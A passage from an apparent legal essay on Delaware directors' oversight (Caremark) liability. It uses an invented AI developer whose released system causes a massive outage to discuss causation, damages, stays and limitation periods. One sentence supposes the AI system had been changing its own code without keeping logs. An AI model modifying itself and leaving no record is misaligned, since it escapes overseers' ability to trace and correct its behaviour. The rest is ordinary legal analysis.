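McCormick cited another Delaware judge who had described the need for a similar earlier warning as a matter of proximate cause. But a warning's similarity to the later harm is better evidence of what the directors knew than of what they could have prevented. If the board had responded to the Indiana violations by ordering every subsidiary to map its buried equipment, the crew in Lawrence might have had an accurate drawing. NiSource was adopting an industry safety standard one subsidiary at a time and had not yet started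 in Massachusetts, where adopting it sooner might have prevented the explosions. McCormick called the delay regrettable in hindsight, but no law required the standard, so the directors could choose how quickly to adopt it. Their choice could have been a but-for cause of the loss without being a breach of duty.

NiSource's board had a safety committee that met five times a year, and Allen had accepted in the Caremark case that a well-designed system will miss things. The 2015 notice would therefore have been more useful to shareholders if the board had set up no reporting system, because shareholders could then have argued that a proper one would have delivered the warning. McCormick did not decide which test of causation applies, who bears the burden, or whether an oversight claim has the same elements as a tort.

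### What an informed board would have done

In the hypothetical AI accident, shareholders would have to say what the directors would have learned from a proper reporting system, what they would then have decided, and how that decision would have prevented the outage.

A reporting system can pass on only what somebody at the company knows. If no engineer foresaw that the AI system might disable hospitals and payment networks, even the most diligent board would not have heard about the danger. Shareholders could reply that such a board would have ordered more tests, which would have exposed it. But directors have a duty to try to set up a way of hearing about risks, and a judge may be reluctant to extend that duty to discovering risks nobody at the company knows about. Shareholders would have a stronger case if the engineers knew they couldn't explain the system's behavior but had no way to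 tell the board.

Even if an informed board had insisted on a safeguard, a criminal who used the system to cause the outage might have got around it. Evidence about the attack could settle the point. Shareholders would have a strong case if the criminal used a method that the developer's testers had already reported and knew how to block.

Now suppose a rival was about to release a similar model, which the criminal could have used instead. Outsiders would have suffered the same $500 billion of harm whatever the developer's board did. But their claims would have been against the rival, and the developer would have kept its $65 billion. The board's failure caused the company's loss even though it made no difference to the public, so the corporate-loss requirement makes causation easier to prove in this case. The requirement would help less if AI companies divided the cost by market share, as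 the opioid distributors did, because the developer might then have paid part of it even if the criminal had used the rival's model.

The directors' best argument may be that they could lawfully have released the system even after hearing the warning. The business judgment rule would probably protect a board that had listened to the engineers, weighed the danger and gone ahead. Shareholders would therefore have to show that these particular directors would have stopped the release, perhaps by pointing to how they responded to other warnings. The directors' argument fails if the release was illegal, because directors doing their duty would have had to stop it.

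### When better reporting would only have improved the odds

Often the evidence will support nothing firmer than a probability. Suppose everyone accepts that the release had a 10 percent chance of causing the accident, and that proper reporting to the board would have cut the chance to 6 percent. In 100 such releases, there would be ten accidents without proper reporting and six with it. Reporting would have prevented four of the ten:

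(10% − 6%) ÷ 10% = 40%

In a civil case, the side with the burden of proof must usually show that its version of events is more than 50 percent likely. If there is only a 40 percent chance that reporting would have prevented the accident, the shareholders would lose. The directors would win even if they had the burden instead, because there is a 60 percent chance that the accident would have happened anyway.

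The burden of proof matters when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the chance of an accident was 10 percent without proper reporting, and experts put it at 4 to 8 percent with proper reporting. Reporting would then have prevented 60 percent of accidents at the low estimate and 20 percent at the high one. A judge who resolved doubts against disloyal directors, as Shapira expects, could choose the 4 percent estimate and find them liable.

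The 6 percent figure also depends on how the board would have reacted to a proper report. Suppose postponing the release to make repairs would have cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 2 percent, and informed directors were equally likely to postpone it or go ahead. The chance of an accident after a proper report is then the average of the two, 6 percent. If the law had forbidden the release until the repairs were done, a judge could assume that the directors would have postponed it. Reporting would then have prevented eight accidents in ten, and the shareholders would win. A clear legal prohibition could therefore help them prove causation as well as bad faith.

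The calculation also assumes that better reporting would never cause an accident. But a board alarmed by a report might order a hasty repair that creates a new fault. Suppose such repairs caused two of the six accidents that happen with proper reporting. Only four of the original ten would remain, so reporting would have prevented six of them, or 60 percent. The total with reporting would still be six, but the shareholders would now pass the more-likely-than-not test. To make this argument, they would have to say that the reporting they wanted was dangerous, which might be awkward.

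These figures describe accidents in general, but investigators would learn something about the one that happened. Suppose that four of the ten possible accidents come from a fault that engineers had noticed, and six from faults that nobody knew about. Reporting would almost certainly have prevented the outage if investigators traced it to the known fault, but would have made no difference if they traced it to one of the others. After the Boeing blowout, investigators could point to four missing bolts, but an AI system's failure may be much harder to trace, especially if the system had been changing its own code without keeping logs. If the directors had knowingly allowed that, the case for resolving doubts against them would be particularly strong, because they would have helped to create the doubt.

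Shareholders may also recover part of the loss if a diligent board would have made the accident less severe. Hand would have let the receiver try to prove that Andrews could at least have "broken its fall". Suppose the outage was unavoidable, but a board with proper reports would probably have required a shutdown plan that ended it after one day instead of seven. If the developer's loss grew evenly over the week, a one-day outage would have cost about $9 billion, and the directors could owe the other $56 billion.

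If none of these arguments raises the figure above 40 percent, shareholders might still succeed under a substantial-factor test, since a failure that accounts for four accidents in ten is not trivial. But this would stretch the test beyond its usual purpose, which is to deal with causes that would each have been enough to do the harm. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, so neither counts as the cause under a but-for test. The same problem arises if all nine directors ignored a danger. Each could say that the other eight would have outvoted him, so a but-for test applied to each of them separately would excuse the whole board. The substantial-factor test avoids that result, but it is less clear that a judge would use it to make directors pay for a loss that would probably have happened anyway.

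Under the stricter test, the directors would owe nothing, even though their neglect added 4 percentage points to the chance of a $65 billion loss, an expected cost to the company of $2.6 billion. A board that neglected its duty in the same way before every release would impose that expected cost each time and, on these figures, never have to repay any of it.

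## Risks and harms that have not yet cost the company anything

Suppose the directors of NiSource, the energy company, had heard about the near miss with a sensing line in 2015 and knowingly done nothing. If shareholders had brought an oversight suit the following week, three years before the explosions in Lawrence, they would have had good evidence of bad faith. But they would have had almost nothing to recover, because the near miss had cost NiSource almost nothing.

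A near miss can still cost a company money. Suppose the invented developer's system cuts off a hospital's computers for a minute one night and harms no patient. The developer spends $50 million finding the cause and $200 million repairing the fault. If proper reporting to the board would have prevented the incident, the directors caused the $50 million loss. They didn't cause most of the $200 million loss, because a diligent board would have paid for the same repair before the release. But if that earlier repair would have cost only $120 million because no customers were using the system yet, the directors' neglect also caused the extra $80 million. The total of $130 million is an ordinary corporate loss that invoices can prove, and it doesn't depend on how large the disaster could have been.

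The incident also gives the board a warning. If the directors ignore it and the system later shuts down hospitals across the country, shareholders will have a warning that closely matched the accident, which NiSource's shareholders lacked.

### Harm whose legal cost is undecided

After an accident, a company may not know for years how much it will have to pay, so Delaware judges often make shareholders wait to pursue their oversight suits. Parsons (2012) explained why in *Brenner v. Albrecht*, a case about the solar panel maker SunPower. Accounting staff in the Philippines had deliberately understated expenses to match the company's internal forecasts, and SunPower had to correct its accounts for 2008 and most of 2009. Investors sued the company and its executives for securities fraud. Martin Brenner, a shareholder, then brought an oversight suit on SunPower's behalf. He wanted the directors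 and officers to repay about $8 million that the company had already spent on accountants, lawyers and consultants, plus whatever the fraud case would cost it.

Parsons put Brenner's suit on hold, partly because SunPower would have been arguing against itself. The company was denying in the fraud case that its executives had done anything wrong, while Brenner, suing on its behalf, would have tried to prove that they had ignored warnings. The executives were likely to be witnesses in both cases, so Brenner would have had to discredit people whom SunPower needed a jury to believe. An admission or a ruling in his suit might also have stopped the company from defending itself in the fraud case.

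The other reason was that nobody knew the size of the loss. Parsons relied on *Brudno v. Wise*, a 2003 decision about a similar derivative suit, for the rule that a claim for reimbursement is not ripe (ready for a court to decide) "until the liability for which indemnification is sought is determined". He added that directors need to know how much they might owe before they can decide how hard to fight and how much to spend on lawyers.

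By then SunPower was likely to pay something. The federal judge had just let the fraud claim proceed, and Parsons cited figures showing that more than 80 percent of securities class actions that get that far end in a settlement. But he still couldn't measure the loss. He also paused the claim for the $8 million, which didn't depend on the fraud case, because interest could make up for the delay and trying the suit in two parts would be wasteful. Brenner could ask to resume when the fraud case was finally dismissed or at the end of the year, whichever came first.

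The same difficulty arises when a company injures the public. In 2014 a broken pipe at a Duke Energy site in North Carolina spilled 39,000 tons of coal ash into the Dan River. According to Courthouse News, three Duke subsidiaries pleaded guilty to nine charges and agreed to pay $102 million. Shareholders sued the directors while state regulators and environmental groups were still suing the company. Noble (2015) paused the shareholders' suit, *In re Duke Energy Corporation Coal Ash Derivative Litigation*, so that Duke would not have to defend its conduct in the other cases while attacking it in this one.

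The shareholders objected that the directors had too much personal interest in the delay to request it. Noble answered that the pause was for the company's benefit, and that the directors remained in charge until someone showed that they had forfeited the court's usual deference. But he was wary of a long delay because memories fade and the other cases might be delayed too. Fox Business' *Duke Energy asks 6-month halt of shareholder suit* reports that Duke wanted six months. Noble granted two and a half months in a ruling issued almost four months after the hearing.

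Such pauses are usually hard to get, but easier when the other litigation could cost the company a great deal, according to the law firm Morris James in *Court Of Chancery Grants Stay Of Derivative Case*. In another case, the court paused a suit against Zimmer's directors even though a jury had already found that the company willfully infringed a patent. Zimmer was appealing, and the harm was still "dependent on the outcome", as Morris James quotes the ruling. By contrast, Noble let Molycorp shareholders resume a paused suit in 2014. Morris James explains that they wanted a different kind of damages, which did not depend on whether the company lost a securities case.

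Vice Chancellor Cook still applied the rule about reimbursement claims in July 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Compel and Third-Party Defendant's Motion to Stay*. The dispute concerned trusts for the people of Bikini Atoll, and a former trustee wanted another trustee to cover its legal costs. Cook paused that claim because the former trustee would be entitled to nothing if it lost the main case. He let the former trustee keep collecting evidence for the main case, so pausing a reimbursement claim need not stop the whole lawsuit.

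A judge who waits for the victims' cases to end can base the award on what the company actually owes. An earlier estimate could be far off. If the hypothetical developer has an even chance of owing its victims $60 billion or nothing, an award of $30 billion, the average of the two, would turn out to be either $30 billion too low or $30 billion too high.

*Conceptualizing Caremark* points to a compromise in the opioid suit against Walmart's directors, where the court said it could try the directors' fault first and determine the damages after the cases against the company were over. This deals with the unknown amount, but the company would still be arguing against itself. If a Delaware judge found that the AI developer's directors had knowingly ignored the danger, the patients' lawyers would cite that finding in their suits against the company across the country. For a company facing claims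 that large, a full pause of the directors' suit seems more likely.

### When the time to sue runs out

Shareholders presumptively have three years to bring an oversight claim, but it is hard to say when that period begins if a board has neglected a danger for a decade. In the AmerisourceBergen opioid case, Laster compared several ways of dating such a claim and chose separate accrual. Under this approach, each time directors consciously decide to do nothing, a new three-year period starts for that decision. In April 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery used the same approach to reject the argument that Walmart's shareholders had sued too late.

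*Conceptualizing Caremark* gives the example of a board that ignored failing opioid controls from 2006 to 2012. If a single period ran from the first decision, the shareholders' deadline to sue would be in 2009. Under separate accrual, each decision starts its own period, so they could sue over the last one until 2015. Laster was also willing to count back from the day the shareholders went to court for the company's records, which can be long before they file the main suit. The period stops running while shareholders can reasonably trust their directors to be acting in good faith. Walmart argued that shareholders should have lost that trust once it disclosed its failure to follow the opioid rules. The court found the disclosure too general because it did not mention specific duties that Walmart had accepted in an earlier settlement with its regulator.

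These rules are generous to shareholders, but they date a claim from the directors' decision and not from the company's loss, which could cause trouble if the loss comes much later. Suppose the AI developer's board hears in 2027 that the system once cut off a hospital for a minute, decides to ignore it, and never considers the matter again. The developer publishes a full account of the incident, and the disaster comes in 2033. If the account contained enough to end shareholders' trust in the directors, their time to sue over the 2027 decision may have run out in 2030, when the developer had lost almost nothing. They could have sued by then and asked the court to pause the case, but the suit would have been strange because the disaster hadn't happened yet. A judge might avoid the problem by holding that there is no claim until there is a loss, or that the board made a new decision each year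 to do nothing. If the developer had kept the incident secret, the time limit would probably have been paused, making the directors easier to sue.

### A danger with no accident

Now take the developer on the day after it releases the system, when nothing has gone wrong. On the earlier figures of 10 percent and 6 percent, the directors' neglect has added 4 percentage points to the chance of the accident, with these expected costs:

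Cost to the developer: 4% × $65 billion = $2.6 billion

Harm to outsiders: 4% × $500 billion = $20 billion

Shareholders who sued that day would recover nothing for either. The developer still has its $80 billion and will probably keep it. If the accident happens, shareholders may still recover nothing, because better reporting would have had only a 40 percent chance of preventing it.

People who sue over a risk of future injury face a similar rule. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a Canadian decision confirming that the "risk of future harm is not compensable". In *Baker v. Croda* (2023), a suit over emissions from a chemical plant, the Delaware Supreme Court held that an increased risk of illness without physical harm is not an injury under Delaware law. In both cases, people sued a company that had exposed them to danger. A judge might be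 harder on disloyal directors, but a derivative suit for damages still requires a loss to the company.

Legal scholars have considered a related problem with climate change, which Winden (2023) says in *Caremark's Climate Failure* exposes companies to "catastrophic risk to their assets and market values". This risk fits a derivative suit better than an AI accident does in one respect, because a flood that destroys a company's own factory costs the company money immediately, without any outsider having to win a lawsuit first. Until the flood comes, however, the factory is undamaged, and shareholders have no more to claim than they would against the AI developer's board.

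Williams (2025) builds on an earlier analysis which concluded that directors must already consider climate risks to their company when they plan its strategy, oversee its legal compliance and decide what to tell the public. The argument rests mainly on the duty of oversight, especially where the climate threatens a "mission-critical" part of the business. If that is right, a board that has never discussed flooding at the company's only factory is already in breach of its duty. But the directors may owe nothing unless the delay has already cost the company something, such as a higher price for a sea wall. The breach would also be hard to prove, and *More Than Mission Critical* calls oversight claims "famously difficult to plead", though it sees them as a tool shareholders can use to make boards take climate risk into account.

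Winden considers ways to make fault easier to prove. Judges could apply the duty of oversight to business risks generally, relying on experts inside and outside the company to identify the risks a board should have monitored. Or they could move oversight back to the duty of care, so that shareholders would no longer have to show that directors knowingly disregarded a risk. Neither change would help when a risk has not yet caused the company a loss. Moving oversight to the duty of care might also reduce what shareholders recover, since a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness.

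Damages may not be the only thing that matters. Winden cites surveys in which American directors did not see climate change as an important subject for their boards, while Australian and Canadian directors ranked it among their companies' top challenges. He suggests that different liability standards may explain this. But the countries also differ in other ways, and a survey of directors' opinions does not show that their companies are safer.

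### Premiums, interest and share prices

Insurers and lenders can charge a company for a danger before anything goes wrong. If an insurer learns that the developer's board ignores safety reports and raises the premium, or a bank raises the interest rate, the developer spends more money, just as SunPower did when it hired accountants. Shareholders could reasonably argue that this is a present loss and that they need not wait for an accident, but it is unclear whether a Delaware judge would agree.

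The plaintiffs would have to show that the board's neglect caused the increase in premiums or interest, which is difficult if premiums have gone up for every AI developer. The amounts would also be small. If an insurer's policy pays at most $1 billion, four extra percentage points of risk would add about $40 million to its expected payout, and perhaps slightly more than that to the premium. The bank might not charge more at all, since the developer could lose $65 billion and still have $15 billion left after paying its debts. Neither can charge for a danger it doesn't know about, so a board that hides its neglect well may leave no sign of it in the company's premiums or interest payments.

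Share prices seem more promising because shareholders bear all of the company's expected loss. If investors learned what the board had done and believed the figures above, the developer's shares should lose about $2.6 billion in value. A judge would then have an estimate from people with their own money at stake, which may be better than a paid expert's. But share prices move for many reasons, and an expert would still have to separate the effect of this news from the others.

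The bigger problem is that the developer hasn't lost any money. As with any fall in share price, it would do so only in special circumstances, such as when it sells new shares. If the directors paid damages for the fall and the danger then passed, the price should recover, and they would have repaid a loss that no longer existed. If the accident happened, a judge would have to subtract the earlier $2.6 billion from any award for the $65 billion.

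### Should directors pay for the risk itself?

There is a serious argument that a court could award the $2.6 billion anyway. Imagine 100 developers, each with a board that neglects its duty in the same way before the same kind of release. Together they will have ten accidents instead of the six they would have had if the boards had done their duty, and the four extra accidents will cost them $260 billion. Nobody will be able to tell which four were extra, so each of those ten boards can say that its own accident would probably have happened anyway, and all of them may escape liability. If each of the 100 boards instead owed $2.6 billion as soon as its company released the system, the total would also be $260 billion. Directors would be liable for the risk they created, whether or not an accident followed. The rule would also cover a disaster so large that no court was left to hear a claim,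 because the directors would owe the money beforehand.

The obvious objection is that most risks never materialize. Ninety of the 100 developers will have no accident, yet they would collect $234 billion for losses they never suffer. The other ten would collect $26 billion toward losses of $650 billion. The payments would compensate companies very poorly and would in effect be a fine on directors, paid to the shareholders of companies that mostly suffered no harm.

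Someone who cares about deterrence might not mind this, since the point would be to make directors more careful, but the fine would have to rest on estimates that nobody can check. The 10 percent and 6 percent are invented, and for a real AI system experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Investigators can look for the fault that caused an accident once it has happened, but until then there is only expert opinion, and a shareholder could probably find an expert to say that almost any board had made some disaster more likely. The need to prove bad faith would stop many of those suits, but it wouldn't improve the estimates.

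Risks also change. The developer's engineers might find and fix the fault a week after the release, before it had caused any loss. A court that had already awarded $2.6 billion would then have to decide whether the directors should get their money back. Waiting for an actual loss avoids that question, but it also lets directors escape liability when they are lucky.

The directors could not pay $2.6 billion, so the practical effect would depend on their insurance and on whatever smaller sum a court or a settlement made them pay. Even the full award would be only 13 percent of the $20 billion in expected harm to outsiders, because it would still be based on what an accident would cost the developer.

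## Counting the profits of lawbreaking against the loss

Breaking a safety law can earn a company more than it costs, even after a disaster. Suppose a statute required the hypothetical AI developer to finish safety tests before releasing its system, and the directors knowingly let it skip them. By reaching the market months early, the developer made an extra $70 billion, part of its $80 billion in net assets. The accident then cost it $65 billion. The developer is still $5 billion richer than if it had obeyed the law, so its directors could argue that it has lost nothing.

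They would be right under the net-loss rule, which sets damages at the company's losses from lawbreaking minus its profits from it. Shapira reports in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that judges and scholars have long suggested this rule should apply. But Bubb and Cohen mention that the law professor Elizabeth Pollman has noted disagreement over whether the old net-loss cases still carry authority. The parties in the Facebook case settled before a judge could choose a measure of damages.

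### Hush money and an unpaid telephone bill

A New York company ran a roller coaster at Niagara Falls and did much of its business on Sundays, when state law required it to close. Some people threatened to stop the Sunday business unless the company paid them, and its manager, Samuel Robertson, gave them $800 to keep quiet. A shareholder, Roth, sued to make him return the money to the company. Robertson answered that he had acted in the company's interest, which may well have been true. Wheeler (1909), in *Roth v. Robertson*, ordered him to repay it anyway, because the payment was illegal and "bad in morals".

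Wheeler did not ask how much the company had earned on the Sundays that the $800 payment protected. If it earned more than $800, it kept those earnings and also got back the money it had spent to protect them. Roth benefited as a shareholder, although he apparently had not objected when he first heard about the payment.

New York's highest court took a similar approach in 1947. Shareholders of Remington Rand alleged that its directors had moved factories and cut production purely to punish workers for their part in a labor dispute. The court held that directors could be liable for a company's loss from an "unlawful or immoral act". Although the workers were the obvious victims, any damages would have gone to Remington Rand for its own losses from the moves and cuts.

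Seitz (1974), in *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company*, relied on both decisions. AT&T had provided about $1.5 million of services for the Democratic Party's 1968 convention and almost four years later still had not collected the money. Shareholders sued, calling this an illegal campaign contribution. The trial judge dismissed the suit because directors normally decide which debts are worth pursuing. Seitz, writing for a federal appeals court, revived it, reasoning that directors have no such discretion if failing to collect the debt is itself a crime.

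Seitz added in a footnote that New York law apparently required shareholders to show that the violation of a statute had also caused the company "independent damage". AT&T's shareholders could point to the missing $1.5 million. But if the party had later done AT&T a favor worth $2 million, the directors could have argued that the company came out ahead. Nobody tested that argument, because the trial court dismissed the directors for having too little connection with Pennsylvania, where the shareholders had sued. Only three of roughly 300 AT&T board meetings since 1952 had taken place there, according to the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1975).

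These cases establish that a benefit to the company does not excuse an illegal act, but they leave open whether the benefit reduces the damages. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, included a general obligation to obey the law in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*. Such an obligation may have little force if the company's profits from the illegal act can cancel the damages. Bubb and Cohen cite a 1991 article by Patrick Ryan for this problem.

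### A mine explosion and an $8.5 billion merger

Delaware's best-known statement about profitable lawbreaking followed an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in April 2010, which killed 29 people. Massey's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee mine safety. Alpha Natural Resources, another coal company, then agreed to buy Massey. The merger would transfer Massey's claim against its directors to Alpha, so the shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to block it. They complained that the board had obtained nothing for the claim, which they valued at between $900 million and $1.4 billion, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (2011).

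Leo Strine, then a vice chancellor, thought the shareholders probably had a valid oversight claim. He explained that profit would not excuse the directors because "Delaware law does not charter law breakers."

He nevertheless let the merger proceed. The shareholders had based their valuation on the financial harm the disaster did to Massey, but a claim is worth only what someone can prove and collect. Nobody could say what the directors owed until Massey's own liability was settled. The directors' insurance covered at most $95 million, about 1.1 percent of the merger price, and the Delaware Business Court Insider (2011) reports that this was "not material in the context of an $8.5 billion merger". Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* explains that the insurer might not have paid even that, because the policy probably excluded willful acts.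 Stronger proof of bad faith would therefore have weakened the shareholders' claim on the insurance.

The directors' expert was the economist and lawyer Daniel Fischel. In 1982, he and Frank Easterbrook had written that managers "have no general obligation to avoid violating regulatory laws, when violations are profitable". In the Massey case, he addressed only the monetary value of the claims. According to his firm's own account, Compass Lexecon's *Massey Energy Derivative Litigation*, he argued in an affidavit that the economic evidence did not show that they had substantial value.

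After the merger, the shareholders' suit was on hold for five years. In 2017 the court dismissed it because they no longer owned shares in Massey. The court reasoned (opinion on FindLaw) that Alpha should control the claim because it had taken on Massey's liabilities for the disaster and paid for its assets, including the claim. No judge had to decide whether to subtract what Massey had saved by neglecting safety from the loss.

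### The case for subtracting the profits

Damages normally put the injured party back where it would have been without the wrong. Suppose the AI developer's early release earned it an extra $40 billion, rather than the $70 billion in the original case. If the company had obeyed the law, it would have had $40 billion in net assets. The early release raised that to $80 billion, and the $65 billion loss then reduced it to $15 billion. The company is $25 billion worse off than if it had obeyed the law, so damages of $25 billion would repair the injury. The table compares the two cases.

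| | Illegal profits of $40 billion | Illegal profits of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets if the developer had obeyed the law | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Net assets after the accident | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Damages under the net-loss rule | $25 billion | Nothing |
| Damages under the gross-loss measure | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| Harm to outsiders | $500 billion | $500 billion |

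The gross-loss measure does not subtract the profits from the loss, so directors would owe $65 billion in both cases. If they could pay it, the developer would have $80 billion again, as if it had broken the law without consequences. Its shareholders would keep the profits of the violation while the directors bore the whole cost. Supporters of the net-loss rule reasonably call this a windfall.

Pollman has described even net-loss recovery as an "insurance policy" for shareholders, who gain when lawbreaking pays and recover their losses when it doesn't. A gross award would be more generous, because they would profit in either case. In theory, they might then be glad to elect a reckless board, but they could not count on collecting the award, since no board could pay $25 billion, let alone $65 billion.

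Under the net-loss rule, only the extra profit from breaking the law should be deducted from the loss. Suppose the system earned $60 billion, but the developer would have earned $20 billion by finishing the tests and releasing it later. The profit from lawbreaking is then $40 billion. Nobody can observe what the lawful release would have earned, so each side's expert would have to estimate it. If judges resolve such doubts against disloyal directors, as Shapira expects, the deduction could be smaller than the directors wanted.

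### The case for ignoring them

Shapira calls the net-loss rule "anachronistic and bad policy" in this setting. Under the rule, directors' liability for acting in bad faith depends on whether their scheme lost the company money. If the lawbreaking was profitable, the claim is worth nothing and no lawyer will bring it. He recognizes the windfall problem but thinks there are better solutions than excusing the directors, such as paying the money to the people who were hurt.

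The net-loss rule also fits awkwardly with how shareholders prove bad faith. In *Conceptualizing Caremark*, Shapira reads a 2023 ruling in the Walmart opioid case to mean that directors can't safely rely on advice that the company is breaking the law but faces only a small penalty. A memo showing that an early release would earn far more than the likely fines would therefore be strong evidence of disloyalty. Yet if the company earned those profits, the rule would let the directors deduct them from the company's loss.

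Bubb and Cohen give a more theoretical argument, based on the legal scholar Robert Cooter's 1984 distinction between prices and sanctions. A price is a charge for something the law permits, such as a tax on each ton of pollution, while a sanction is a penalty for something it forbids. A factory facing the tax is supposed to decide how much to pollute, but a driver facing a fine for running a red light is supposed to stop, however valuable the trip. Governments tend to forbid conduct when they know what they want people to do but can't measure the harm of doing otherwise.

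If that is right, a company can learn little from the size of a penalty about the harm it would do by breaking the law. Fines under the Clean Water Act depend on the type of violation and how many days it lasts, and don't measure the damage to a river. The federal sentencing guidelines increase a company's fine if senior managers were involved, though a spill is equally harmful whether or not they knew about it. A developer that treated the $1 million maximum fine in California's SB 53 as the price of ignoring that law would pay it to earn $40 billion.

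Companies may also influence the penalty. Shapira gives the example of the Duke Energy coal ash spill. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a shareholder suit over the spill in 2017. The majority thought Duke's "cozy" relationship with its regulator did not show bad faith, because the shareholders had not proved illegal corruption. Strine, by then chief justice, dissented. He pointed out that the company had helped finance the campaign of the politician who oversaw the regulator, and had used the connection to head off lawsuits by citizens.

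The profits are an equally poor measure of what society gained. Bubb and Cohen observe that a bribe may take a contract from a company that would have done the work better or more cheaply. Likewise, some of the AI developer's early profits would come from customers who would otherwise have waited for a rival still finishing its tests. These sales are worth much more to the developer than to society.

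Bubb and Cohen would therefore keep the net-loss rule for boards that neglect ordinary business risks, where the duty exists only to protect shareholders, and use the gross-loss measure for boards that neglect legal compliance. If the net-loss rule applied to compliance too, directors would owe the least for the most profitable violations. Under the gross-loss measure, shareholders would still have to prove causation, but their lawyers would have a claim worth bringing even when the violation made money.

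The precedents for this proposal are weak. Bubb and Cohen rely on cases in which Delaware courts made disloyal fiduciaries give up their gains even though the company had lost nothing, but concede that those cases don't determine how to measure damages for poor oversight. Taking a director's illicit profit leaves him about where he would have been if he had been loyal. But a gross award could bankrupt a director who made nothing from the violation, which might be justified as deterrence but not as compensation.

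### The harm that neither measure counts

Under either measure, the damages directors owe bear little relation to the $500 billion of harm. The gross award equals 13 percent of that harm, and the net award equals 5 percent or nothing. If the outage had cost shopkeepers another $200 billion that they couldn't sue for, the damages would be the same.

If Congress capped victims' claims at $10 billion, victims would recover less, and the developer's loss, and so the gross damages, would fall to $15 billion. An early release that earned $40 billion would then be profitable even after the accident, so net damages would fall from $25 billion to zero and the directors would not have to pay.

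Bubb and Cohen considered basing damages on social harm and concluded that this measure is "neither available nor appropriate". They say it is unavailable because the law a company broke does not put a figure on the full harm. This argument is more convincing for bribery than for an accident. Parametrix estimated large companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and an expert could presumably make a similar, if rough, estimate for an AI system that shut down hospitals and payment networks.

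The claim that the measure would be inappropriate is harder to dispute, since the money would go to the developer. If the directors somehow paid it $500 billion, its net assets would rise from $15 billion to $515 billion, more than six times their level before the accident. The victims would still have only the $60 billion they had already collected from the developer.

### Taking back what directors and officers gained

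Shareholders can instead seek whatever disloyal directors or officers gained for themselves, even if the company lost nothing. Shapira's example is performance pay that they received while the company was skirting regulations. Such a claim could succeed even if the lawbreaking was profitable, and even before any accident. On the day after the illegal release, the AI developer would have no loss to recover under either measure, but shareholders who could prove bad faith might still sue for the bonuses that the release had triggered.

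The amounts would be small compared with the harm. Suppose the developer's five top officers received $300 million in bonuses and shares for the release, and its nine directors each earned $400,000 a year for two years. If a court ordered them to return all of it, the developer would recover about $307 million, which is less than half a percent of its own $65 billion loss and about 0.06 percent of the harm to outsiders. The directors' share might not be recoverable, because they would have earned the same fees if the developer had obeyed the law. Profits from insider trading, which Facebook's shareholders also sought, could be far larger, but they don't come from a failure of oversight.

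Most of the money would have to come from the officers, who are harder for shareholders to sue. The board can often keep its power to decide whether the company sues an officer, even when shareholders have a good case against the directors. In 2021 the judge who let Boeing's shareholders pursue the directors over the 737 MAX crashes dismissed their claims against the officers, because nobody had argued that the directors were beholden to the officers. Shapira thinks judges should trust boards less with that decision, since officers who had to defend themselves might reveal what the directors had done wrong. The shareholders' lawyers also have a reason to ask for damages instead, because damages are usually larger and liability insurance can pay them.

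Clawing back officers' pay could still discourage some lawbreaking. An officer who stands to earn a $50 million bonus for an early release has less reason to skip the safety tests if a court can take the bonus away. But the officer would lose the same $50 million whether skipping the tests risked an hour's outage or a catastrophe.

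## Whether oversight suits should answer for harm to outsiders

An officer who gives back a bonus and a director who repays the company's loss both pay sums that have little to do with how much outsiders suffered. Critics of the corporate-loss requirement can therefore argue that the threat of an oversight suit gives directors too little reason to prevent catastrophes. They can reason that directors take more care when they may have to pay for neglect, but that in these suits directors pay according to what the company lost, which in a catastrophe is much less than what everyone else lost.

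### Do directors respond to liability?

The evidence that liability makes directors more careful is limited. The legal scholar Todd Haugh argued that the 1996 Caremark decision had materially improved compliance, and noted that companies were spending far more on it by 2011. Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, is not persuaded, because any of several other changes over the same period could explain the spending. Prosecutors pursued foreign bribery much harder, the Justice Department began offering companies agreements that let them avoid a conviction, and Congress passed laws requiring better controls. She also cites a finding that only 5 percent of boards have a compliance committee.

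Arlen thinks the duty did little at first because it was so easy to satisfy. Directors could meet it by receiving brief reports on policies and training, without ever hearing about the violations the company had detected. If so, their inaction shows only that they faced very little liability, not that they ignore it.

Some companies respond to lawsuits by trying to avoid them. Bubb and Cohen report that eXp World Holdings, a real-estate brokerage, cited pending derivative litigation as a factor in considering reincorporating in Texas, where oversight suits are much harder to bring. Its directors evidently cared about the litigation, but reincorporating would not make anyone safer.

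Arlen writes that most directors' insurance policies don't cover bad faith, which ought to make directors fear oversight suits. Bubb and Cohen point out that Delaware lets a company insure its directors even against liabilities it isn't allowed to reimburse, and insurers did pay the Facebook, Cencora and PG&E settlements. These accounts can both be right, because a policy may exclude willful misconduct but a settlement avoids any finding of it. Directors who can settle within their policy limits have less to fear than one would expect from the law, although the insurer may raise the premium or ask for better controls. Liability probably influences directors, but it is hard to say how much.

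### How much the corporate-loss requirement matters

Damages are tied much more firmly to the company's loss. In 2020 Vice Chancellor Glasscock let an oversight suit proceed over an AmerisourceBergen subsidiary that had illegally repackaged cancer drugs. Zharov (2023), in *In Search of the Caremark Junction*, quotes his reminder that any recovery would go to the corporation and not to "that corporation's victims".

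Writers who think the duty of oversight already covers AI tend not to discuss the corporate-loss requirement. Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* argues that shareholders could bring a successful claim over a board's sustained failure to oversee AI-related harms, perhaps even when routine use of AI causes foreseeable harm, but it does not discuss what the company must have lost. The Stanford Law School essay on self-improving systems focuses on what directors knew and which reports they received. A board member who read only these two works might expect to be liable for any harm an AI system caused the public. Petrin comes closer to addressing the requirement, explaining that harm to outsiders can lead to claims against the company, which in turn expose its directors to claims.

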